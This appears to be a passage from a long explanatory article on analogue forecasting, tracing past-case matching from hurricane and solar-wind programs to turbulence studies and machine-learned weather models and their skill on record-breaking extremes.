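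Swiss researchers later extended the method from one ski area to all of the Swiss Alps, using ten winters of data from 59 stations. This version looks up the danger level that human forecasters assigned on similar days, rather than avalanches. It matched the official level on about 52% of days. The Swiss warning service has since added machine-learning models, as Pérez-Guillén, Techel and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the performance and explainability of an avalanche danger forecast model*.

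### Hurricane tracks, and why regression won

The winds that steer a hurricane follow patterns of place and season, so storms that pass the same spot in the same direction often continue along similar tracks. In 1970 Hope and Neumann used this tendency to build HURRAN, short for "hurricane analog", at the US National Hurricane Center. According to *A Technique for Using Synoptic Analogs* (Grimm, 1979), the program searched 703 tracks dating back to 1886. The center required its official forecast to stay inside the area where HURRAN gave the storm a 50% chance of being.

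Neumann and Leftwich (1977), in *Statistical Guidance for the Prediction of Eastern North Pacific Tropical Cyclone Motion*, explain how a sister program for the Pacific worked. A past storm counted as a match if it

- had passed within 1.5 degrees of latitude of the current storm's latitude;
- had moved north or south over the previous 12 hours by nearly the same distance, to within 0.6 degrees;
- had moved east or west by nearly the same distance, to within 1.8 degrees.

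Two further conditions, on longitude and date, were so loose that every storm passed. If the search found ten or more storms, the program shifted their tracks to start from the current position, turned them towards the current heading and gave the closest matches more weight. It then fitted an ellipse to the positions for each lead time and used its centre as the forecast.

If the positions follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the share of them within c standard deviations of the centre is

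P = 1 − e^(−c²/2)

Half of them lie within 1.18 standard deviations and 95% within 2.45, so the 95% ellipse is about twice as long and wide as the 50% one. For Hurricane Iva on 29 August 1976, the three-day ellipses used 61 past cases. The 50% ellipse extended 500 kilometres (4.5 degrees of latitude) from its centre along the longer axis, and the 95% ellipse extended more than 1,000 kilometres.

When the search found fewer than ten storms, the program gave no forecast. This happened for 30 of 197 three-day forecasts in 1976, an unusual season, when the storm was behaving oddly and guidance was most valuable. Looser search conditions would have reduced the failures but mixed different kinds of storm. The conditions were already so loose that the program forecast nearly every storm to move west-north-west at 8 to 10 knots. Those forecasts worked for Iva, but Hurricane Liza moved strongly northwards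 that September, and the forecasts put it much too far to the left.

The archive caused part of this error. Its compilers prepared it for forecasts at sea and ended many storm tracks shortly before or after the storms reached Mexico. Cold water also ended many northbound storms early. Tracks that lasted three days therefore came mostly from storms that kept moving west, and the program had too few examples of storms that turned.

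*An Alternate to the HURRAN (Hurricane Analog) Tropical Cyclone Forecast System* (Neumann, 1972) introduced CLIPER, a regression on climatology and persistence, to fill the gaps. The Pacific version uses seven numbers: the date, the latitude, the longitude, and the storm's northward and eastward speeds over the past 12 hours and over the 12 hours before that. These numbers, with all their squares and products, make 35 predictors. The regression always gives a forecast because it uses all the past storms at once. Neumann and Leftwich report that on average it also did better than analogues in ordinary situations, where it was not supposed to be needed.

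The yearly error figures are less clear. The table gives average errors in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), with the number of forecasts in brackets, from the 1974, 1978 and 1979 editions of the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Cyclone Forecast Verification*.

| Year and lead time | HURRAN | CLIPER | Official forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, two days | 297 (31) | 193 (63) | 199 (62) |
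| 1974, three days | 357 (26) | 298 (43) | 346 (41) |
| 1978, two days | 258 (44) | 300 (68) | 315 (59) |
| 1978, three days | 344 (24) | 398 (41) | 408 (33) |
| 1979, two days | 142 (74) | 171 (106) | 155 (98) |
| 1979, three days | 185 (62) | 245 (89) | 234 (83) |

HURRAN had the smallest errors in 1978 and 1979, but it made only about 50 to 70% as many forecasts as CLIPER. It made none for storms without enough precedents, which are probably the hardest to forecast. In 1974 it had the largest errors despite this likely advantage. Determining which method was better would require comparing them on the same storms.

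A later list by the center, *NHC Tropical Cyclone Forecast Verification*, marks HURRAN as retired. An updated version of CLIPER is still used as a baseline that other track forecasts have to beat to show skill. Physical models have since become good at predicting the winds that steer a storm, so the archive now adds little to track forecasts.

Researchers also tried analogues for storm intensity, which was harder to forecast. According to Grimm, Wagoner's (1973) analogue forecasts of central pressure in North Pacific storms were about as good as the official ones, and a similar scheme by Foster (1973) gave "encouraging" results. Grimm used the Navy's analogue model to find past weather maps like the current one, then used those maps to predict whether a tropical depression would grow into a storm. He reports success for North Atlantic depressions from 1974 to 1977.

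Observations from 1974 suggest a limit to this approach. Research ships off Senegal measured a disturbance that soon became Tropical Storm Alma and six others that did not develop. Reeves and Ropelewski compared them in 1977 and found nothing unique in the motions of the air that became Alma. If the measurements cannot distinguish disturbances that become storms from those that do not, an analogue search that uses the same measurements cannot predict which ones will develop.

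### The solar wind

The solar wind takes about four days to reach the Earth at 400 kilometres a second. Fast wind can set off or strengthen *magnetic storms*, disturbances of the Earth's magnetic field that can harm satellites and power grids. The wind delivers magnetic flux at a rate of −V·B, where V is its speed and B is the northward part of its magnetic field. This rate is 2 millivolts per metre for a wind of 400 kilometres a second with a southward field of 5 nanotesla, and 7 millivolts per metre for a wind of 700 kilometres a second with a southward field of 10 nanotesla. If the field points north, the rate is negative and a storm is unlikely, so forecasting storms requires forecasting the magnetic field as well as the speed.

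The fastest steady solar wind comes from *coronal holes*, regions where the Sun's magnetic field opens into space. The Sun turns once in about 27 days as seen from the Earth, so a hole that sent fast wind towards us last month may do so again. The simplest forecast, *recurrence*, is an analogue forecast that always takes its analogue from 27 days earlier and predicts the speed measured then.

In 2017, Owens and colleagues used a search to choose the past dates for what they called a "similar day" forecast. *Post-processing Probabilistic Forecasts of the Solar Wind by Data Mining Similar Scenarios* (da Silva, Parlikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that in such methods, a program compares the last few days of measurements with every stretch of the same length in the record. The solar wind speeds that followed the closest stretches form the ensemble. The weakness is that measurements near the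 Earth give no sign of a new stream until it arrives.

Physical models start from maps of the Sun's magnetic field and can see a new stream coming, but they are imprecise. The one that da Silva and colleagues used estimates the speed near the Sun, in kilometres a second, as

V = 285 + 625/(1 + f)^(2/9) × (1 − 0.8·e^(−(θ/2)²))³

where f measures how much the magnetic field spreads out on its way from the surface, and θ is the distance in degrees from the edge of the coronal hole. With f = 5, the speed is 307 at one degree from the edge and 607 at three degrees. The model's resolution is only two degrees, so a small error in the position of the edge can double or halve the forecast.

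Forecasters at the US Space Weather Prediction Center told the team that they judge such a model by how well it has done recently and by what it predicts next. The 2026 method uses both to search for similar past states. Each state consists of the last 12 hours of measured speeds, the model's predictions for the same 12 hours, and its predictions up to the target time. With values every six hours, a three-day forecast has 16 numbers to match. The archive holds about 16,000 such states from 2010 to 2020.

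The program finds the 275 nearest states and weights each by one over its squared distance. It then adds the model's errors on those occasions to today's prediction, instead of using the speeds that followed, much as the locally incremental method adds past changes to the present state. If the model predicts 600 kilometres a second and its errors in three equally close cases were −100, −80 and +20, the average forecast is 547. The program fits a bell curve to the results to get the probabilities. The curve has to be lopsided because the wind is rarely much slower than 300 kilometres a second but can be far faster.

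The table gives the typical error of the speed forecast in kilometres a second. Recurrence had an error of 94.7.

| Days ahead | Model alone | Model with matched errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.7 | 71.5 |
| 2 | 103.3 | 83.7 |
| 3 | 103.5 | 87.3 |
| 5 | 107.7 | 92.6 |
| 7 | 114.7 | 99.6 |

The physical model alone never beat recurrence, but with the matched errors it did so for five days. The probabilities were also reliable, since at every lead the measured speed fell inside the middle 50% range between 50.0% and 50.6% of the time. The gain shrinks as the latest measurements become less useful. Da Silva and colleagues did not test against plain persistence, which may be harder to beat one day ahead.

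The test excluded matches within one solar rotation of each forecast but allowed matches from later years, so a forecaster at the time would have had a shorter archive. The eleven years of data cover only one cycle of solar activity. The physical model leaves out eruptions from the Sun, which cause many of the worst magnetic storms. Da Silva and colleagues deliberately kept eruptions in the measurements, so the forecast range widens to allow for one, but the method cannot predict a particular eruption.

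Forecasters retired only the hurricane program, although it had the fewest numbers to match. When a few numbers govern the outcome in a regular way, good matches are easy to find, but a regression also works well and uses every case. Matching still has an advantage when the user needs the details of past cases, as the Parsenn patrol did, or when a model's errors depend on the situation in ways that are hard to put into a formula.

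### Measuring unpredictability in turbulence

Turbulent flows pass through their states so quickly that a few minutes of measurements can supply millions of candidate matches. Granero Belinchon and colleagues used such measurements from the Modane wind tunnel to study how differences between matching states grow. Researchers have also studied what that growth measures and which parts of a flow are hardest to predict.

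Frogé, Granero-Belinchón and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between unpredictability and intermittency in shell models of turbulence and experiments*, used a simplified turbulence model with 22 variables. Each variable represents eddies half as wide as the previous variable's, and energy passes from large eddies to small ones. For each variable, they matched three successive values against an archive of about four million, fitted a regression to the 70 closest matches and forecast one short time step ahead.

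For large eddies, the forecast errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the change from one step to the next. For the smallest eddies examined closely, the errors were about as large as that change, so the forecast was no better than persistence. Part of this difference arises because small eddies change faster, so a fixed time step covers more of their lifetime. In both the model and the wind tunnel, the largest errors came in rare, violent bursts, where a method that needs precedents would be expected to fail.

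In *Analog-based ensembles to characterize turbulent dynamics from observed data*, Granero-Belinchón (2026) compared the Modane record with two artificial series made from random numbers. Both had the same correlations over time as the real wind speed, but only one had bursts. He found 200 matches for each state and measured the variance of their successors over time. In all three series, the variance grew with the square of the elapsed time for the first 0.2 milliseconds, then with its two-thirds power, and levelled off after about 94 milliseconds. In the middle range, the elapsed time must therefore increase eightfold for the typical distance between successors to double.

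Random series gave the same curve, so the average rate at which matches separate does not by itself show that a system is chaotic. The correlations alone can produce that rate, at least when the search uses only three readings from one probe and leaves most of the flow unmatched. Lorenz compared whole maps at three levels, so this objection applies less strongly to his result.

In the real flow and the bursty series, matches that started closer together were still closer later on, but in the series without bursts, the starting gap soon stopped mattering. Granero-Belinchón's *Structural and Lagrangian properties of analogue ensembles* (2026) uses further artificial series to show that bursts also make match quality more uneven across a record.

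*Data-Driven Characterisation of Wave-Forced Turbulence Using Time-Resolved Forecast-Error Growth* (Baishya, Kenglang and colleagues, 2026) compares flows by how fast forecast errors grow over the first few hundredths of a second. The team measured water speed in a 17-metre laboratory channel for two minutes at a time, without waves and with waves of three frequencies. The first 60% of each record was the archive. Each state consisted of 30 readings spread over 4.5 seconds, and the forecast was a weighted average of what followed the three closest matches.

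| Waves per second | Error growth rate (per second) | Doubling time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.68 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 0.67 | 3.39 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4.11 | 0.17 |

The order stayed the same with different history lengths, numbers of readings and numbers of matches. The figure for one wave per second is the least certain. Only three of nine shorter stretches of that record showed clear exponential growth. The typical rate in those stretches was lower than the rate for 0.67 waves per second, which reverses the order of the two.

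Slower error growth may also reflect waves left in the data rather than calmer turbulence. Baishya and colleagues subtracted the calculated wave motion from the readings, but each wave record still showed a strong peak close to the wave frequency. Regular motion, such as the tides, is easy to forecast from past cases, so any remaining waves would lower the measured growth rate even if the turbulence had not changed.

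## What does machine learning add, and does it replace the archive search?

The model-analogue searches for El Niño gave every grid point in the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans the same weight. That works if the forecaster already knows which region matters. For next month's temperature in the American Midwest, it is much harder to decide how much weight the sea near Indonesia should get relative to the ground in Kansas. A neural network can estimate such weights from thousands of simulated years. Other networks start from a past case and adjust it to the present. The most successful networks forecast without searching the archive.

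### Learning what to match

Fraedrich and Rückert's metric adaptation adjusted a few weights according to past forecast errors. In 2023 Rader and Barnes did something similar for whole maps, to forecast sea surface temperature years ahead. They trained a neural network to produce a *mask*, a map with one weight for each grid point, so that states that are close under those weights tend to have similar outcomes. Landsberg, Newman and Barnes (2025), in *AI-Informed Model-Analogs*, applied the method to forecasts from a few weeks to two months ahead.

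Let w(i) be the weight at point i, x a simulated state and a a state from the archive. The weighted difference between them is

d = (1/n) Σ [w(i)·(x(i) − a(i))]²

To train the mask, the program

1. takes a state x and a randomly chosen archive state a, and calculates d;
2. multiplies d by a scaling factor to predict how different the weather in the target region will be after the lead time;
3. compares this prediction with the actual difference, which it can look up because both states come from simulations;
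4. adjusts the weights and the scaling factor to reduce the squared error, and repeats this with other pairs.

The weights must average 1, so the program can raise one weight only by lowering others. The scaling factor cannot be negative, so a smaller d always predicts more similar outcomes. After training, the forecaster searches the archive as usual, using the weighted distance, and averages the outcomes that followed the closest matches.

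A mask can change which past map the search picks, as in this made-up example with two grid points. Today's anomalies are 1.0 in the tropical Pacific and 0 in Siberia. Past map P had 0.9 and 1.0, and past map Q had 0.2 and 0.1. With equal weights, the distance d from today's map is 0.51 for P and 0.33 for Q, so the search picks Q. With a mask that weights the Pacific by 1.8 and Siberia by 0.2, d is 0.04 for P and 1.04 for Q, so it picks P. If the Pacific controls the weather in the target region, P is the better analogue.

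Landsberg and colleagues used 33 simulations by one climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100. Nineteen formed the archive, and the other 14 supplied states for training, checking and testing. They first removed the simulations' average warming. They also tested the forecasts on real weather from 1940 to 2024, using ERA5, ECMWF's global reanalysis. The table shows how much the mask improved skill over simpler methods, including unweighted searches over the whole globe and over the target region alone.

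| Forecast | Measure | Gain on simulated weather | Gain on real weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern summer temperature, one month ahead | Average error | 17% | 51% |
| | Ensemble error (CRPS) | 5% | 48% |
| North Atlantic winter winds at 250 hectopascals, one to two months ahead | Share of correct categories | 6% | 1% |
| | Brier score | 19% | 13% |

With the mask, the average temperature error was 6.8% lower than that of climatology. This was a 51% gain in skill over the simpler methods, which implies that their error was only about 4.5% lower than climatology's. The percentage gains look large mainly because the baseline skill was so small. For the winds, the method forecast whether the wind at each grid point would fall in the weakest, middle or strongest third.

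That score is still respectable for this range. On the same measure, a US operational model scored 14% half a month ahead and 8.5% a month and a half ahead, while two Canadian models scored from below zero to 1.5%. The years differed between models, so the comparison is rough. The masked search did better when it forecast a large departure from normal. For the 15% of forecasts farthest from normal, its error was 24% lower than climatology's. Forecasters know how extreme a forecast is when they issue it, so they can tell in advance which forecasts deserve more trust.

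Researchers can also draw a mask on a map and check it against physical knowledge. The temperature mask gave most weight to the central United States, where dry soil can prolong heat, and some weight to the middle latitudes and the seas around Indonesia. The wind mask emphasised the Philippine Sea, part of the Pacific jet stream and the eastern tropical Pacific, where El Niño develops. Landsberg and colleagues tested the wind mask by setting parts of it to zero. Removing surface temperature hurt the forecasts more than removing the winds, and setting the smallest weights to zero improved the forecasts slightly.

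The mask inherits the climate model's errors because the program learned the weights from simulations alone. It is also the same for every starting state, although the regions that matter may differ between an El Niño winter and an ordinary one.

### Matching compressed maps

A search can also compare short lists of numbers that a neural network produces from each map, as the Hong Kong rain system does. In 2020 Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a network to recognise large-scale weather patterns that lead to heat waves or cold spells over North America a few days later. They presented this as analogue forecasting with deep learning, but the network assigned each map to a category instead of retrieving past dates. This made it closer to the old method of sorting maps into weather types than to a search for the nearest past day.

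The system in *Efficient Analog-Initialized Latent Transport for Spatially Coherent Probabilistic Downscaling*, from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, retrieves past dates. A first network turns ECMWF's global analysis into a detailed regional map. The program takes 2,048 numbers from that map, reduces them to 32, rescales those to equal variance, and measures the Euclidean distance between dates. This amounts to a Mahalanobis distance with the minor patterns discarded. The 32 numbers are quick to compare, but unlike a mask, they do not show which region made two dates similar.

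### Starting a generative model from a past case

In the Norwegian system, the first network's regional map is too smooth because the global analysis does not determine every shower and gust. The program therefore draws 20 similar dates from its archive, looks up the difference between the real regional weather and the first network's map for each date, and starts one ensemble member from each difference.

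A second network then adjusts each difference to suit today's weather. During training, the program knows both the past difference F₀ and the true difference F₁ for the training date. It mixes them in varying proportions,

F(t) = (1 − t)·F₀ + t·F₁

where t runs from 0 to 1, and trains the network to predict the required change, F₁ − F₀, from the mixture and the current weather. Suppose that at one place the real temperature was 2 °C above the first network's map on the past date and 1 °C below it on the training date. The required change is −3, and halfway along, the mixture is 0.5. In a real forecast F₁ is unknown, so the network moves the past difference towards its own estimate in 20 small steps.

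Tests on 96 dates in 2025 covered 81 variables, including rain, on a 2.5-kilometre grid over the Nordic region. The ensemble had a lower error than the first network's single map for every variable, and about 54% lower for six-hour rainfall. It overestimated the heaviest rain and, at several heights, the highest moisture values. The system added detail to an analysis of the weather at the same moment, so these scores do not include forecast errors.

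A separate test on 32 dates checked whether the matching itself helped. It compared the matched start with four alternatives.

| Alternative | Result against adjusted matches |
|---|---|
| Plain random noise, then adjusted | Less accurate, with less realistic detail |
| Past dates drawn at random, then adjusted | Less accurate |
| Matched dates, not adjusted | Less accurate |
| Random noise with realistic spatial patterns, then adjusted | More accurate, but with less realistic detail |

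The most important result is in the last row, where a random start with the right statistics gave a lower average error than real past cases. The argument for matching therefore depends on the texture of the individual maps. A river forecaster may need rain that falls in realistic bands, while someone who needs only the temperature at one airport would prefer the lower error.

Training the Norwegian system took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 60,000 processor-hours for a system that works on the full regional grid. But a smaller system trained on the same Nordic data had lower errors for five of six variables in a comparison on 50 dates. The Norwegian system did better only for rain.

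### A rule instead of a search

The global machine-learned weather models use the archive in a different way. Most train on ERA5, usually from 1979 onwards, which is the same record that an analogue forecaster would search. Training produces a rule for one short step:

x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ)

Here x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere, Δt is typically 6 or 12 hours, and θ stands for the network's millions of weights. To forecast ten days ahead, the program applies a six-hour rule 40 times, each time to its own last output, without using the archive again.

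Suppose an archive holds four past values, 1, 2, 3 and 5, which were followed by 3, 5, 7 and 11, and today's value is 4.1. The nearest past value is 5, so a search for the single closest match predicts 11. A line fitted to the four cases, 2x + 1, predicts 9.2. The search needs a past value close to 4.1, but the line needs only enough cases to determine its slope and height. For the same reason, CLIPER could forecast hurricanes that had too few precedents for HURRAN.

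The rule also predicts only six hours ahead, and over that time the weather at a place depends mostly on its surroundings. Van den Dool used this in his 12-hour forecasts, which required a match only within 900 kilometres of the forecast location. The Earth's surface has the area of about 200 circles of that size, so the 54,000 or so six-hourly maps of 1979 to 2015 contain roughly 11 million local examples. Neighbouring examples are similar, and the tropics behave differently from the middle latitudes, but a network can use a cold front over Russia to improve its forecast for Canada. Its global forecast map combines behaviour learned from many places and dates.

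These models avoid the 10^30-year wait for a close hemispheric match because they don't need the whole hemisphere to repeat itself. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, examined which areas' conditions influence GraphCast's six-hour rain forecast near Dubai. Nearby conditions had the most influence, although some influence came from across the globe.

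Chaos still limits the learned models, so forecasters run ensembles of them too.

### How good the learned models were by late 2026

ECMWF runs a machine-learned system, AIFS, every day alongside its physical model. The single-forecast version became operational in February 2025, and the ensemble followed a few months later. ECMWF reports that both beat their physical counterparts for most variables near the surface and higher up. It reports gains of up to 25% for the ensemble, but worse results for temperature at 100 hectopascals, about 16 kilometres up.

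Learned models are now moving into the range where analogues have had the most success. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead in one-day steps, so errors have fewer steps in which to build up. From the second week to the sixth it matches the skill of ECMWF's physical ensemble, and it predicts an important cycle of tropical cloud and rain about eight days further ahead. ECMWF kept 2007 to 2011 out of the training data for testing, because the events that provide skill at this range happen only a few times a year. The masked search covers part of the same range, but the two have not been tested on the same forecasts, so their scores can't be compared.

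The clearest example of practical use is hurricane forecasting. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind model trained on both global analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. The table gives the average error in its five-day forecasts of storm position for 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Error five days ahead |
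|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 230 km |
| GenCast, an earlier DeepMind ensemble model | 335 km |
| ECMWF's physical ensemble | 370 km |

WeatherNext Cyclones gives just over 30 hours more warning than the physical ensemble. It also beat a specialised American hurricane model at forecasting wind speed, which earlier learned models had done poorly. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using it in the 2025 season. Adding it to the average of the other models they use would have cut track errors by 28% and wind-speed errors by 6%, which suggests physical models still contribute a good deal to wind-speed forecasts.

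Independent results for the 2025 storms are similar. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, a DeepMind model that uses the same approach. FGN assigned a higher probability to the observed storm positions than ECMWF's physical ensemble did for about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast did so for 78%. But both models underestimated peak winds.

These systems still depend on a physical model for their starting point, the analysis that a forecasting centre produces by data assimilation with that model. When ECMWF upgraded its physical model in May 2026, the old AIFS ensemble gave worse forecasts from the new analyses, so ECMWF retrained it and released the new version on the same day as the upgrade. A model upgrade can likewise make an Analog Ensemble's archive of past forecasts obsolete. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a learned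 system, now running in real time, that forecasts directly from observations without an analysis.

### Can they forecast what the archive does not contain?

The fitted line in the example above can predict values beyond those in the archive. For a present value of 10 it gives 21, while a search still gives 11. The line's prediction is right only if the same relation holds beyond the archive. A neural network is far more flexible than a line, and its behaviour outside the range of its training data is hard to predict.

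In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested whether a learned model can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the record doesn't contain one. They trained FourCastNet, an early learned weather model, on ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. For one version they removed every map with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which was a quarter of the data. This roughly excludes storms of Category 3 to 5, the strongest categories. For a control version they removed a random quarter that contained none of those storms. They trained five versions in all, each five times from different random starting weights.

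The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hectopascals, the threshold Sun and colleagues use for Category 5.

| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, without strong storms | About the same |
| Strong storms everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
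| Strong storms in one ocean basin only | Below 970 hPa for many storms in that basin |

When the training data contained no strong storms, the network predicted the first day of strengthening but almost none after that. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster would have had no warning of these errors, because the forecasts of ordinary weather and storm tracks were no worse. Keeping deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics in the training data didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from a different source.

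The last row is more encouraging because the network could use strong storms from one ocean to forecast strong storms in another. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as the network trained on everything. An archive search could not do this if it were limited to western Pacific storms, just as the hurricane analogue programs were limited to their own oceans.

Sun and colleagues tested only one model, an old one, but expected their result to apply to newer models because those learn in much the same way. Later studies give a more detailed answer.

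In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a 100-kilometre square. The previous maximum there in the training data was 33 millimetres. Sun and colleagues found in 2026 that GraphCast and AIFS had forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. The models may not have been extrapolating, because similar storms with as much rain or more had occurred elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. To test whether those storms explained the forecasts, the team capped the rain in them at 30 millimetres per 12 hours and continued GraphCast's training on the altered data. Its forecast for Dubai fell to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly.

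GraphCast had therefore relied on precedents from other places, which Sun and colleagues call *translocation*. They suggest that a network may represent similar storms in distant places by similar lists of numbers. A forecast with no precedent in its region would then lie between known cases in the network's representation. This is still speculation, but if it is right, the network does something like an analogue search with a similarity measure that ignores location.

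Having precedents in the training data did not guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast predicted 30 to 60 millimetres of rain for five storms that produced more than 90, although its training data contained a storm with 126. This is partly because the models blur small features, and heavy rain falls in small areas.

A broader test gave a similar result. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that grid cell and calendar month. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, many of them from the same events. GraphCast and another learned model, FuXi, beat ECMWF's physical model at most lead times across all the data, but the physical model beat every learned model on the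 records at almost all lead times. The learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the old record.

Choosing test cases by what happened can favour a model that forecasts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and reached the same conclusion. All the learned models they tested gave a single forecast and were trained to predict the average outcome, which smooths out peaks.

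Alet and colleagues reply to such criticism with their hurricane results. Their model produces an ensemble, which avoids the smoothing, and the storm database adds many more examples of extreme winds. The model halved the ensemble error for wind speed at many lead times. But they trained it on the strongest recorded storms, so the test shows that better examples improve forecasts of rare events. It doesn't show how the model would perform on a storm stronger than any in the database.

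One possible remedy is to add simulated storms to the record. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) calculated small changes to the starting conditions that would turn Hurricane Fiona of 2022, which moved north over the Atlantic, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They found similar solutions for four other hurricanes. An analogue forecaster could search such storms too, much as El Niño forecasters search simulated years. How useful the storms are depends on whether the weather model that produced them behaves realistically in conditions outside the record.

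### What a search still offers

Machine-learning models have replaced the archive search as the main way to use past data to forecast global weather over the next two weeks. The search was never competitive for these forecasts because the archive holds no good matches for the weather across a whole hemisphere. It still has advantages for other forecasts.

One advantage of an archive search is that it shows which past cases a forecast is based on. A patrolman at Parsenn could read what had happened on ten similar days and reject a bad match, but nobody can check a neural network's parameters this way. Past cases can also explain a network's forecast after the event. To find out why GraphCast had forecast the Dubai storm successfully, Sun and colleagues first did what was in effect an analogue search, looking through its training data for similar storms with at least as much rain.

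Low computing needs are a weaker reason to choose an archive search than they used to be. Training one FourCastNet model took about seven days on four graphics processors, but a trained model produces a forecast 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physical one, and ECMWF publishes the weights of AIFS-SUBS. A search is still much easier to set up for something that no global model predicts, such as the output of one wind farm. A user with a few years of records can run it without training anything, and can add yesterday's case to the archive today.

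An archive search is also a useful baseline for a neural network. Climatology and persistence are easy to beat, and a network that beats them may only be reproducing the closest cases in its training data. Comparing the network with a search of the same data shows how much it gained from learning a rule. Landsberg and colleagues made this comparison for their mask and found a gain that was large as a percentage, but only because the search's skill was small. For record-breaking weather, the search would be at a disadvantage because an average of past outcomes can never exceed the highest of them. The comparison would still show whether a network, whose limit is less strict, can forecast higher values than the search.
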